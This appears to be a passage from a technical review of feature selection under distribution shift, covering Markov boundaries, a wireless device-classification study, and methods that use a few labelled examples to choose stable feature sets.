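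Checking features one at a time would not have found the right set. Schweitzer and colleagues set aside the timing statistics and the chosen four, and also removed the six other features whose separation changed most between environments, but accuracy did not improve. One of the chosen four, the spread of data rates across connections, separated the types by 1.30 standard deviations in still networks and 0.04 in moving ones. It was still useful alongside the others, since dropping it lowered accuracy within both environments.

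The size of the gain needs qualifying because the test was not blind. The four features ranked among the nine most important in both environments, and the researchers chose the length and type of ranking by accuracy across the two. A modeller with data only from still networks could not have made the same choice. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) illustrates the risk on hospital data, where scores fell for every method once the researchers selected features without the held-out data.

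Much of the gain also came from a better decision threshold rather than better separation of the two types. When Schweitzer and colleagues reset the threshold using labelled examples from moving networks, the full set's accuracy rose from 0.672 to 0.759. They attribute 0.086 of the 0.192 improvement to the threshold and 0.106 to the features.

### When fewer features help without any shift

A smaller set of features can also predict better when the environment does not change. The Markov boundary of a label consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Under standard assumptions, it is the smallest set that keeps all the information the features carry about the label, but it need not be stable across environments. In the two-feature example, the boundary includes both $S$ and $U$.

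Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, measured the benefit of limiting a model to the true Markov boundary on 3,450 synthetic regression tasks with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 examples each. Training and test data followed the same distribution. The restriction reduced typical error by a median of 35% for ridge regression, 24% for a neural network, 4% for boosted trees and 2% for the lasso, which already removes features. It also reduced error by 18% for TabICL and 12% for TabPFN, two large pretrained models that learn from millions of synthetic tables in advance and then predict from a new table without separate fitting.

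The reason is estimation noise. With $n$ examples, $p$ features that include the boundary, and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, least squares on Gaussian data has an expected excess error of

$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n-p-1}.$$

For $n=1000$ and $\sigma^2=1$, this is 0.25 with 200 features and 0.02 with a boundary of 20. More data from the training environments shrinks the difference but does not remove the harm from a relationship that later reverses. When a small feature set is more accurate, researchers should therefore check whether it is also more accurate within the training environments. In the wireless study it was not, so estimation noise is unlikely to explain the gain.

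Finding the boundary from data was much less successful. One search algorithm finished only 9.4% of the 80-feature tasks within the time limit, and none of the 100-feature tasks. Grow-Shrink, the most reliable of the three algorithms, selected features that beat the full set in 98.9% of the 200-feature tasks for ridge regression but in only 37.4% for TabPFN. Leaving out a boundary feature removes information permanently, while including an unnecessary one adds a little noise that more data will reduce. Wan and colleagues estimate that, for TabPFN, a selected set must contain about 80% of the true boundary before it beats using every feature.

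This asymmetry may help explain why Nastl and Hardt's conservative causal sets performed poorly, since they leave out any feature whose status is doubtful. The loss can be small when a set is less strict. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* reports that on HAPI, a clinical dataset, TabPFN explained 76.1% of the variance in length of hospital stay with all features and 74.5% with an estimated boundary of 21 features.

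### What separates the cases

The small feature set performs better in new environments when using it lowers training accuracy only slightly and the discarded relationships later weaken enough. In the wireless study, it lowered training accuracy by less than one percentage point and raised accuracy on moving devices by 19 points. In Coloured MNIST, using shape instead of colour lowers training accuracy by 10 points and raises test accuracy by 65. In the tabular tasks, the causal sets lowered training accuracy considerably and did not improve accuracy in new environments, because many of the discarded features were stable.

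The training environments show only the accuracy lost by dropping features that are not invariant. A few labelled examples from the new environment can show the accuracy gained there, and Kostin and colleagues calculate how many are needed for linear regression. They give the example of a model that predicts skin cancer from its causes and symptoms in a population whose skin tones differ from those in the training data. One symptom depends on skin tone and is unsafe to use, and another may have changed. Using only the causes is safe, but adding the second symptom improves the predictions if that symptom is stable.

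Their method trains one candidate model for each possible stable set on the plentiful old data. It splits the new labelled examples in half. With the first half, it fits a model to the new environment alone and discards every candidate whose predictions differ too much from that model's. With the second half, it combines the remaining candidates, discards those far from the combination, and repeats. If the first step discards every candidate, the method uses the model trained only on new data, so a poor list of candidates does little harm.

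Let $\Delta$ be the difference in squared error between the best candidate and the next best in the new environment. If there is ample old data and the best candidate is close to optimal, the method needs on the order of $1/\Delta$ new examples, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of surviving candidates. It also needs a minimum number of new examples that grows with the number of features. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples may take on the order of $1/\Delta^2$. For $\Delta=0.01$, these are about 100 and 10,000 examples, respectively, ignoring constants.

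Kostin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably do better than order $1/\Delta$, even with unlimited old data. In the linear causal models they study, large shifts create large differences between candidates, so a few examples are enough to identify a good one. After a small shift, the candidates may be too similar to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one then increases the error by at most $\Delta$.
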